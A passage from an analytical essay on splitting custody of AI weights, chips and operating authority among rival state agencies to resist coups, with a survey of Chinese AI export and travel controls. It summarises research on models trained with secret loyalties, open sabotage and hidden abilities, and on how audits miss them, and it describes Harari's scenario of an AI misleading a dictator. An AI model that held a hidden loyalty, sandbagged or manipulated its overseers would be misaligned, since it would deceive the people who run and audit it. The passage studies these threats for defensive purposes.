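|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photographs | AlexNet | 39–44% |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | ResNet50 | 34–36% |
| Atari video games | A3C | 11–66% |
| Atari video games, with records of earlier play | Rainbow | 39–52% |
| Atari video games, without those records | Rainbow | 70–71% |
| Navigating and solving tasks in 3D environments | IMPALA | 39–51% |

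The size of the missing layer hardly affected how much training it took to replace. Replacing either of two AlexNet layers, one with about 35,000 parameters and the other with nearly 17 million, took about 40 percent of the original training. A thief who could accept a slightly worse model often needed much less. ResNet50 regained 90 percent of its original improvement with 2 to 15 percent of the training first needed to reach that level. The game-playing networks were generally harder to repair because a damaged network cannot generate good examples to learn from, so records of earlier play helped a lot.

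Martic and colleagues warned that much faster methods probably exist, so their figures are upper limits on the difficulty. Even at 40 percent, the protection against a state agency is limited. Forty percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train is about $31 million, which a security service could afford more easily than a private thief. The agency would also need the chips and the training data.

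Tests on language models are more recent and had a different purpose, to make the models smaller. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models lost almost all ability to solve math problems and call software tools. The researchers then retrained them on about 4.5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what such models originally learn from, and ran many of the experiments on laptop chips. Average scores recovered to 65 to 86 percent of their original level, but math scores recovered to only 29 to 58 percent.

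An agency with a fragment of a model might do worse than Dhoka and colleagues did. They removed the least influential layers, while a custodian would withhold important ones, and their training questions resembled the test questions. They also retrained on answers written by the intact models, but the army could collect such answers through its daily use of the ruler's model.

The number of layers removed matters more than which ones, at least for small cuts. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that after retraining, models missing a random quarter of their layers did about as well as those missing a carefully chosen quarter. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best method scored 42 with half the layers gone and 12 with three quarters gone. If three agencies each held a third of the layers, one acting alone would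 lack two thirds of the model and have little to build on, while two together would lack only a third and might rebuild a usable model. The comparison is rough, because the experiments removed scattered layers and each agency would hold a continuous block. But it suggests that dividing the layers this way is much better at stopping one disloyal agency than two working together.

Staff who moved from site to site could also copy one fragment at a time and join the copies later. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps changing the fragments so that copies made at different times do not work together. In a much simplified version, the first site multiplies everything it sends by 5 and the second divides everything it receives by 5, so the answers stay the same. Later, both sites switch to 8. A copy of the first fragment made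 before the switch does not work with a copy of the second made after it.

The real system uses large tables of random numbers instead of a single multiplier. With a change every 30 seconds, it added about 3 percent to the delay of a model with about a billion parameters. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched fragments took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train one from scratch. The prototype also worked during training, adding 1.6 percent to the time, so the trainers would not need to keep the whole model in one place.

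Long and colleagues ran all their tests on one machine and assume that most participants are honest. Fragments copied at the same moment still fit together, so all the sites could reassemble the model if they colluded. An attacker could also work out how to convert between fragments copied at different times by sending identical text through the network at both times. Long and colleagues consider this easy to prevent among volunteers on the internet, but an army that writes the model's inputs would be better placed to try it.

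### Calculating with shares and encrypted numbers

With secret sharing, the agencies can run a model without any of them having readable weights. They split every weight into three shares, as with the key, and calculate on the shares without putting them together, a technique called secure multiparty computation. Addition is easy. Each agency adds its own shares of two numbers, and the three results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder, because

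(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

expands into nine products, and six of them combine one agency's share with another's. The agencies have to exchange messages to deal with those six, and writing a single token takes billions of multiplications.

This is in principle the strictest form of split custody, since the whole model never exists anywhere once the agencies have divided it, but researchers relax it to save time. *MPCache* (2025) explains that PUMA, a system for three parties, gives each party two of the three shares. Each party can then compute three of the nine products by itself. But any two parties can pool their shares and read the weights, so the security service and the data-center agency could take the model without the army. PUMA's guarantee also assumes that the parties follow the procedure and at most try to learn from what they see, but a hostile agency might send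 false numbers to spoil the answers.

Even with this relaxation, the method is very slow. PUMA took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours, compared with less than eight seconds on a machine that writes 40 tokens a second. *Comet* (2025) reports that two models of similar size needed more than an hour to write 16 tokens under multiparty computation. Communication took up over 90 percent of that time, so faster chips alone would help little.

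Smaller models do better. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers took about three seconds to process a 128-token text using BERT-large, an older and much smaller model that analyzes text but does not write it. Each run sent 2.4 gigabytes between the servers and used up 37 gigabytes of key material that someone had to prepare in advance.

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token text in 366 seconds on one H100. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds under the same conditions. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes using homomorphic encryption to generate text with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Processing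 the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each generated token then took 544 seconds.

Both systems encrypt the user's text but leave the weights readable on the server. They would hide the army's questions from the data center but would not stop it from copying the model, which is what the ruler needs to prevent. Encrypting the weights as well would add to the delay, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an especially large amount of computation, as *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains.

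*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that trusted execution environments are the only practical protection for running language models. The later measurements support that conclusion for any system an army would use daily. A ruler might still use multiparty computation for a small model that answers one important question a week, such as whether a message really comes from him.

### Chips that stop without permission

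Locks on the weights protect one particular model, but they do not stop the data-center agency from running a different one on its chips, such as a model with open weights. A lock on the chips would prevent this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether a job is allowed. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and the designers could also make it disable the chip permanently.

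Before running a job, the device could require a license, which is a file with a valid digital signature from one or several authorities. Petrie and colleagues intended the design for rival governments, but it would also suit rival agencies. The data-center agency would have the chips, while the security service and the army would each have a signing key. The signers would need the agency's chips to run anything, and the agency would need their signatures, even to run a stolen or downloaded model. Any signer could also stop every chip by not renewing the license.

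The license has to expire because a chip's owner controls the messages that reach it and can therefore block an order to stop. The owner cannot forge the permission the chip needs to continue. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the devices could stop unless they received a regular firmware update, for example every three months.

A ruler would have trouble choosing how long each license should last. Plotters who seized the data center could run the model for up to three months on a three-month license, but for an hour at most on an hourly one. Hourly licenses, however, would require each signer to approve 8,760 renewals a year. If each of three signers independently missed one renewal in a thousand, and each miss stopped the chips for an hour, the chips would be idle for about 26 hours a year.

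Nobody knows what such chips would cost or how much they would slow a model down, because the design is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also note that whoever sets the rules could easily gain great power over how people use the chips. In the ruler's scheme, he would have to watch the office that wrote the firmware as well. Ordinary chips would have no such lock, so he would also have to keep his agencies from buying any.

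### One server is enough

A plotter who obtained readable weights would need very few chips to run them. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fills about one terabyte. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has about 1.46 terabytes, enough to hold the model and leave more than 400 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Some of the models they tested used about half a byte per parameter. In that format, a trillion parameters would fill about 500 gigabytes and fit on three B200s or on one older server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s. A model several times larger would need a few servers.

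Controlling the data centers therefore limits how many copies of a model can run, but it does not prevent one from running. One copy can serve many people because a chip can process several requests at once. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a single H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model handled a hundred requests at a time, though each took longer. A much larger model on an eight-chip server would have different limits, but it could probably serve a small planning staff.

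Some copying does not require the weights. Long and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers imitated translation systems by querying them, and another study that recovered part of a commercial language model with a limited number of queries. An army that stored several years of a model's answers could use them to train its own. The new model would probably be weaker than the original, but neither the security service nor the data-center agency could shut it down.

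Suppose the ruler's data centers contain 10,000 eight-chip servers and a group of officers has hidden one more. Their server has a ten-thousandth of his computing power, which is too little to monitor a population, run the army's supply system or train a successor to the model. It may be enough to draft false orders, search stolen personnel files for officers who could be bribed, and look for weaknesses in the palace's communications. Guarding the data centers therefore protects the ruler well against a plotter who wants to replace thousands of soldiers and officials with AI, but very little against a dozen officers who want AI to help them plan.

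## Who trains, checks and updates the model

Locks on the weights and chips determine who can run a model, but not what it has already learned. If the people who trained or fine-tuned it taught it to favor one general, it will favor him wherever it is used, even if every key and signature is valid.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies three standard aims of information security to AI. Confidentiality means keeping the weights and data secret, availability means the system works when people need it, and integrity means nobody has secretly altered the model, its training data or the machines. Split custody mainly protects confidentiality and somewhat reduces availability. It does little to protect integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne think governments and companies neglect.

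The trainers also have each new model first. Developers use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them and may never release some of them, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). In the ruler's scheme, the trainers could be using a new version while the three agencies were still examining it.

### Undisclosed loyalties

A secret loyalty makes a model serve one person or group, and whoever plants it does not disclose it to those who operate, audit or use the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how freely the model chooses what to do. They range from a model that gives one fixed answer when a certain phrase appears to one that looks for ways to help its beneficiary in every task. Someone can plant a loyalty at any stage of training by influencing what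 the model learns from.

A plotter might need to change only a narrow part of the model's behavior. Suppose the ruler uses a model to rate his officers' reliability. If it rated everyone accurately except the twelve who were planning a coup, it would pass most tests but fail to identify the plotters.

The main worry is scale, because a human spy works in one office, whereas Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. If AI had replaced the human supporters a plotter would otherwise need, those systems could carry out much of the coup themselves. A compromised model that helped to train its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them. Governments already rely on AI for everyday work. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64 percent of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week.

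Something similar has already happened, apparently by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the case alongside experiments in which researchers planted loyalties on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of mid-2026 were not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind of secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for its beneficiary in every situation.

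*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted aims that nobody planted. Someone has to plant a secret loyalty, and the authorities can catch that person and exclude them from further work. There are also few likely beneficiaries. For American developers, the essay estimates about 25 high-priority suspects, or as many as 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. An autocrat's list might be shorter, but it would help him only if his auditors could recognize a loyalty when they tested for one.

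### What auditors have found

Researchers measure this by giving a model a hidden aim and asking people or AI agents who do not know the aim to find it. Auditors do well when the model does not try to hide its aim. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models at the AI company Anthropic, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work openly. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. The AI auditor's own reports identified only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was plain in single conversations but disappeared in the averages.

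Models that hide their abilities are much harder to check. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and the other team had 160 working hours to identify those two. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly flagging the three that didn't. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than random guessing. The first team had given the other three models odd but harmless habits, which the auditors mistook for signs of concealment. Results from a single team of auditors can't establish a general success rate.

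More access often helps auditors, but they have to know how to use it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time using conversation alone. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. On the hardest models, no tool added more than about two percentage points. Tools that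 read a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but made results worse on the harder ones. One tool, meant to make models more honest, made them report faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the ruler's problem. The researchers trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that favored one politician, but only under a narrow condition. Auditors tried five ways of prompting the models, without looking at the weights. They never found the loyalty when they did not know who the politician was. When they knew, their best result was finding it in 17 percent of 30 attempts on one model. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition got the models to act on the loyalty, but one model without this training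 also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying they were. In the easiest of three diluted sets, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating had been planted, compared with one of three in the hardest. These numbers are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler material could escape such a check. Still, one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. The ruler's auditors would therefore need the trainers' records at least as much as the finished weights.

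An auditor's chance of finding a planted flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found racial bias in medical models more often than gender bias, and age bias least often. The auditor did best when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

### Rival agencies as auditors

Rival agencies would know who was likely to benefit from a model's loyalty, which the auditors in most of Lamerton and Roger's tests did not. The security service would check for loyalty to the army's commanders, and the army would check for loyalty to the head of the security service. Neither would look hard for loyalty to its own chief, but the other agencies would.

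Suppose they test for 25 suspects under 100 different conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, or 50,000 conversations in all. Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search would need too much computing power, but a state could probably afford a test of this size. At 10,000 tokens per conversation and RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, it would cost under $2,500, and even a hundred times that is a small sum for a government. Thinking of the right conditions is harder, because a loyalty that takes effect only on the eve of a coup may never appear in a peacetime test.

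Rivalry also gives the agencies a reason to make false accusations, and even honest audits produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 versions contain a planted loyalty, and that an audit catches 60 percent of those but flags 10 percent of the clean ones. (The figures are invented, though 60 percent is close to the best result in *AuditBench*.) The auditors would flag 12 versions correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 11 percent of their alarms would be genuine. A version that passed would still have a 0.9 percent chance of containing a planted loyalty, down from 2 percent before the audit.

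If the auditing agency also invented charges against another 98 clean versions, only 6 percent of its accusations would be true. It would not need to forge evidence, because an official could pick one strange answer out of thousands. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor saw some warning signs even in the two clean models. If the ruler waited until two agencies raised the alarm independently, and the auditors were honest, 42 percent of the joint alarms would be genuine, but he would catch only 36 percent of the planted loyalties. Two agencies might also mistake the same harmless behavior for a planted loyalty.

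The ruler could require each accuser to submit the exact prompts and the model's answers so that others could repeat the test. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a referee scored how clearly the auditors' evidence supported their charges. The ruler would also need a referee, who could clear a tampered model or condemn a sound one.

Auditors also depend on the agencies they are investigating. The security service can withhold the weights, the data-center agency can withhold the chips, and the trainers can withhold their records. Forethought expects that auditors may not get enough access to a model's internals or training data, perhaps on grounds of safety, national security or intellectual property. In the ruler's scheme, an agency might refuse in good faith, because split custody is meant to stop anyone, including an auditor, from holding both the weights and the chips. An auditor with permission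 to train the model could also secretly make it loyal to himself.

The agencies could reduce this risk by letting auditors work on a copy, on closed machines, while the other agencies watch. The ruler would release only the original, after checking its digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a weight. The auditors' software needs the same care. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the models, since someone who can corrupt a model's training might also corrupt the AI that monitors it. If the trainers supplied all three agencies with the same AI auditor, the ruler would in effect have only one audit.

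### When the danger is the model itself

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that a dictatorship is more vulnerable than a democracy to an AI that gains influence over its leader. Such an AI would still face courts, legislators and newspapers in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may have to manipulate only one person, who is often suspicious and short of honest advice. Harari cites the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled what news reached him. In Harari's modern version, a security algorithm wakes a dictator at night with a report that his defense minister is about to kill him, and requests approval to strike first. The dictator has no time to check the report, so either decision leaves him at the mercy of the minister or the algorithm.

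The best reply is that independent sources of advice matter more than the number of people who decide. Judges, ministers and editors who all consult the same model could be misled together, whereas a dictator who consults three models from separate developers gets three opinions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends cross-checking models in this way to detect planted loyalties, because one person is unlikely to have compromised every developer. Dictators are also used to distrusting whoever controls their information, as Tiberius showed when he eventually had Sejanus executed.

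The reply is weaker against misalignment, because developers face the same technical difficulties and their models may have the same faults. The essay also predicts that one developer will probably get far ahead, leaving no equally capable model to check its work. An autocrat who relies on a single national model is already in that position, and Harari's warning applies to him most directly. He could check it against an older or foreign model, but he would have to decide which one to believe when they disagreed.

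Splitting custody among officials does not give the leader a second opinion, since all three agencies handle the same model. The encryption that keeps the army's questions private also prevents the other agencies from noticing when the army gets bad advice. They could stop the model if they knew something was wrong, but it might be misleading them in the same way. Several complete models from separate trainers would protect the leader better, but each agency that held one would then have the whole capability.

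### Twelve weeks to clear a new version

Each new version of the model needs its own audits. If the security service, the data-center agency and the army audit it one after another, and each takes four weeks, the army can start using it 12 weeks after the trainers finish it.

The best open-weight models lag about three months behind the best closed ones. For each leading open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and had grown by one day each day since.

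Even if the ruler's trainers matched the world's best closed models, the army's newest version would be 84 days old on arrival, only nine days ahead of what anyone could download. If the agencies review one version at a time, each will be 24 weeks old when the next arrives, so the army's model will be 18 weeks old on average, or slightly over four months. The research group Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. On average, then, the army's model would be no better than a free one, and it would be worse if the ruler's trainers were themselves three months behind.

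These comparisons use general tests, and the army's model might be more useful because it can search the army's files. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score earlier with private models. But the gap matters little for ordinary work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, and concludes that both can do jobs that take less than eight hours.

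Even a loyal supply officer with a deadline therefore has good reason to download a model and run it on a server in his headquarters. His office then has the weights, the chips and the operating authority, and no other agency can stop it. If fifty offices do the same, there are fifty complete AI systems outside the ruler's scheme. He can forbid this, but his officials would have to enforce the ban, and many of them would be using the same models.

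Researchers have already planted secret loyalties in open-weight models, so a downloaded model may have one too. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe, so an auditor of those models could not run the check that worked best for Lamerton and Roger. The ruler can question the people who trained the model the officer would be replacing, but the downloaded model's trainers may work in another country.

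### Faster reviews and emergency releases

If all three agencies reviewed a new version at the same time, they could clear it in four weeks, and the army's model would be six weeks old on average. The advantage remains even when reviewers demand changes. Suppose each agency has a one-in-five chance of demanding a change to the weights at the end of its review, and any change sends the version back to the start.

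| Order of review | Nobody demands a change | One-in-five chance of a demand at each review |
|---|---|---|
| One agency after another | 12 weeks | about 19 weeks on average |
| All three at once | 4 weeks | about 8 weeks on average |

Simultaneous reviews are also more independent, because no agency can copy an earlier verdict. But three teams would need the weights and chips at the same time, so more people would have a chance to copy the model and fewer chips would be available for daily work. The army would still have to wait for the slowest agency before getting the new version.

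Some changes, such as security fixes, cannot wait even four weeks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The software that runs the ruler's model will also have flaws, and attackers could exploit them during the weeks of review.

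The ruler could allow emergency releases, with the full review done afterward. But then whoever can declare an emergency can bypass the other agencies, and a plotter could save a tampered version for a crisis or provoke a crisis to get it released. Forethought warns that governments scrutinize AI less in a crisis, when they may rush to deploy it. Emergency releases could also become routine, since an army tired of waiting would claim that every new version was urgent.

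A narrower rule would be safer. The agencies could use the emergency route to repair the surrounding software but not to install new weights, and permission could expire after two weeks unless all three had finished their reviews. If the weights caused the emergency, the data center could return to the last version that every agency had cleared. The army would lose some performance, but the trainers could not slip in anything new.

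## Who holds weights, chips and operating authority today

Governments get most of their advanced AI from companies. A company trains a model, and a ministry or an army then buys access to it, receives a copy, or downloads weights that the company has published. This arrangement is a little like the ruler's scheme, with firms in place of some of the agencies, until the customer has its own copy and its own machines. The customer then holds the weights, the chips and the operating authority itself.

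| Arrangement | Weights | Chips | Who operates the model for the state | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, closed commercial models | The developer | The developer or a cloud company | Officials, as customers | The developer, or the state by ordering it to |
| China, open models on military networks | Anyone, including the army | The army | The army | The army's own commanders |
| United States, Los Alamos | OpenAI and the laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory's scientists | The laboratory and its superiors |
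| United States, Claude on classified networks in early 2026 | Anthropic, with copies on cleared servers | Cloud contractors | The Defense Department | The department and the contractors |
| United Arab Emirates | Local developers, and American firms for their own models | Mainly the G42 group | State bodies and G42 | The ruling family; Washington can withhold new chips |

### Chinese firms and the weights they publish

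Private companies train China's leading models. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also called Zhipu) each have some closed models and some with open weights, according to the Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so these companies are giving away capable models.

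Chinese companies publish model weights with the state's consent. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly prevent a company from publishing weights, and that officials must therefore have found the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. He suggests some possible reasons. Developers abroad who build on a Chinese model may go on to buy Chinese cloud services, and a start-up with a famous model attracts investors and staff. Because chips are scarce in China, a company may also be unable to serve all its users while it trains its next model, and publishing the weights lets them run the current one on their own machines.

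In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. In the foreword, their chairmen write that China's cabinet, the State Council, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power support the leading developers through heavy losses. Officials who pay for computing have some say in who gets it. They have far less control than the ruler's scheme would give a single agency, which would run the machines and could stop every model on them.

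### Controls at the border

In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met the large AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, including some not yet released. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, attended. Reuters reported this, citing three people who knew about the talks. One of them said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law, and raised the idea of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

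On October 16 China's commerce ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export the country bans or restricts (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposed additions concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The commerce ministry's security and control bureau issued the joint notice and took comments until November 15.

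Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any listed technology. It has to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. Companies must also register exports already under way. A foreign takeover counts as an export too, because it gives the technology a foreign owner or controller.

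After that, companies would need a license to export a restricted technology and could not export a banned one. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, a commerce ministry spokesperson says the treatment of a restricted model would depend on how foreigners get it.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They send requests to it through an app, a website or an API (a link between programs) | Outside the rules |
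| They run a light version on their own devices | Outside the rules |
| The company installs it on its own cloud abroad | License, possibly automatic |
| The company installs it on other machines abroad | License |
| The company publishes the weights | Automatic license |
| The company has already published the weights | Outside the rules |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign bank that sends questions to a model in Hangzhou receives only answers, whereas a bank that installs the model receives the weights. The ruler's split-custody scheme depends on the same distinction, since his army would receive answers while the security service kept the weights. Chinese officials have already written this distinction into a draft rule, but they apply it to foreigners.

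The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the rest if the aim was to keep weights scarce. A developer would find it easier to publish its weights worldwide than to install them on one foreign customer's servers, and after publication the rules would never apply to the model again.

Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports further details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The controls would cover a large model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The operations and parameter thresholds can cover different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A 2-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters on every token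 would therefore pass 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One that used 100 billion would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the operations threshold, but its total size could still bring it under the rules.

The proposal would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data". State-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) confirms that the ban would extend to agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure and core government work. According to Xie and Huang, the proposal would also ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws.

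Registration seems to have gone quickly for companies that wanted to publish. On October 22, six days after the notice, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote.

### Limits on staff

The Chinese state has tightened control over AI staff more than over model files. Government agencies have told leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they need approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources and did not name the agencies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers ask senior researchers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that their work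 may expose them to state or commercial secrets. Employers present the request sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarizes a second Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's sources expected the list to grow.

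These reports describe a practice whose legal basis is unclear. The published law is narrower. Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) gives the text of a State Council regulation on leaving and entering the country, which came into force on September 15. Under Article 4, if a citizen breaks the rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security, the commerce ministry and other relevant departments may forbid that person to leave. The same article limits two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years, but sets no term for this one. Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban tells the immigration authorities to enforce it and normally gives the person written reasons. It need not tell the person anything if that might affect national security. (An English version appears in Sinocism's *Regulation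 of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).)

Lawyers differ somewhat on how far the regulation reaches. Song and Guan (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, point out that it does not generally require people to get approval to leave the country. It therefore can't be the reason an engineer who has broken no rule must ask permission for a holiday. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a particular export law. The sentence on technology does require a breach, so Song and Guan seem closer to the text. CISTEC is right, however, that the practice came before the law. The press had already reported in March that China was preventing the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up that the American company Meta was buying, from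 leaving the country.

### Which agency does what

China's controls on AI involve a good many agencies, and the evidence for each agency's role varies.

| Measure | Who runs it | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Export registration and the proposed export controls | Commerce ministry, jointly with the science ministry | Official notice |
| Exit bans for technology offences | Commerce ministry and other departments decide; immigration authorities enforce | Published regulation |
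| Travel approval for AI staff and some relatives | Unnamed agencies, with help from employers | Anonymous sources |
| The order to Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus | State planning agency | Press reports |
| Clearance for American investment in AI firms | State planning agency and others | Press reports |

The planning agency deals with investment and ownership. In April it ordered Meta to give up Manus, and late that month it and several other agencies told firms including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance. Nothing in these reports suggests that it holds a key to any company's model or can shut down a data center.

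The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, would be the natural custodian in a scheme like the ruler's, but neither the export notice nor the articles on exit bans name it. Those articles mention other "relevant" departments, which could include it, and it may well be one of the agencies that approve travel, though this is a guess. Its role would probably grow if officials made leaking AI technology a national security offence, as they discussed in the summer. Even then, it would investigate people who lost the weights, not hold the weights itself.

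### What the Chinese army can run by itself

The best public evidence on military use comes from purchasing records that the two House committees examined. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, Prokerala, 2026) describes the records.

- In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where it could adapt them for local use.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with both Qwen (Alibaba's model) and DeepSeek.
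- In May it asked for comments on a project to run four families of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) entirely on an internal network with no internet connection. It wanted to use them to write software and build agents.
- In July it specified DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records, and DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training ground where personnel practice attacks on computer systems.

Purchase notices record what an office hoped to get. The committees identify no live operation that relied on DeepSeek, and an office that asks for a command system may end up with a chatbot that few officers use. But the notices show what the military thinks it is allowed to have. A unit that received the system described in the May notice would have the weights, chips and operators on one network, and no company or civilian ministry could cut it off.

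The unit would not need a large installation either. At half a byte per parameter, a model at the proposed export limit of 2 trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so it would fit on a single eight-chip server like those described earlier. China's chips may have less memory than NVIDIA's best, in which case the unit would need a few servers.

The army also has little to fear from a developer that refuses to help. It has four families of models to choose from, so it could drop any one of them, and no developer can recall weights that the army has downloaded. A developer does have leverage over the next version, because it might keep that version closed.

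In the House report's annex on Zhipu, the committees say that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and they have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between it and Zhipu. The report does not describe any of the discussions. The visitors may have come about a software contract, to inspect the company's security, or to see an unreleased model. Only seeing an unreleased model would give the bureau something that the rest of the armed forces could not download. The two chairmen were also arguing for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to emphasize military links.

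If such a channel exists, the soldiers deal directly with the developer. A ruler who wanted a custodian between his army and its AI would have made the soldiers go through an intermediary.

### A coup-proofing split, or a fence against foreigners

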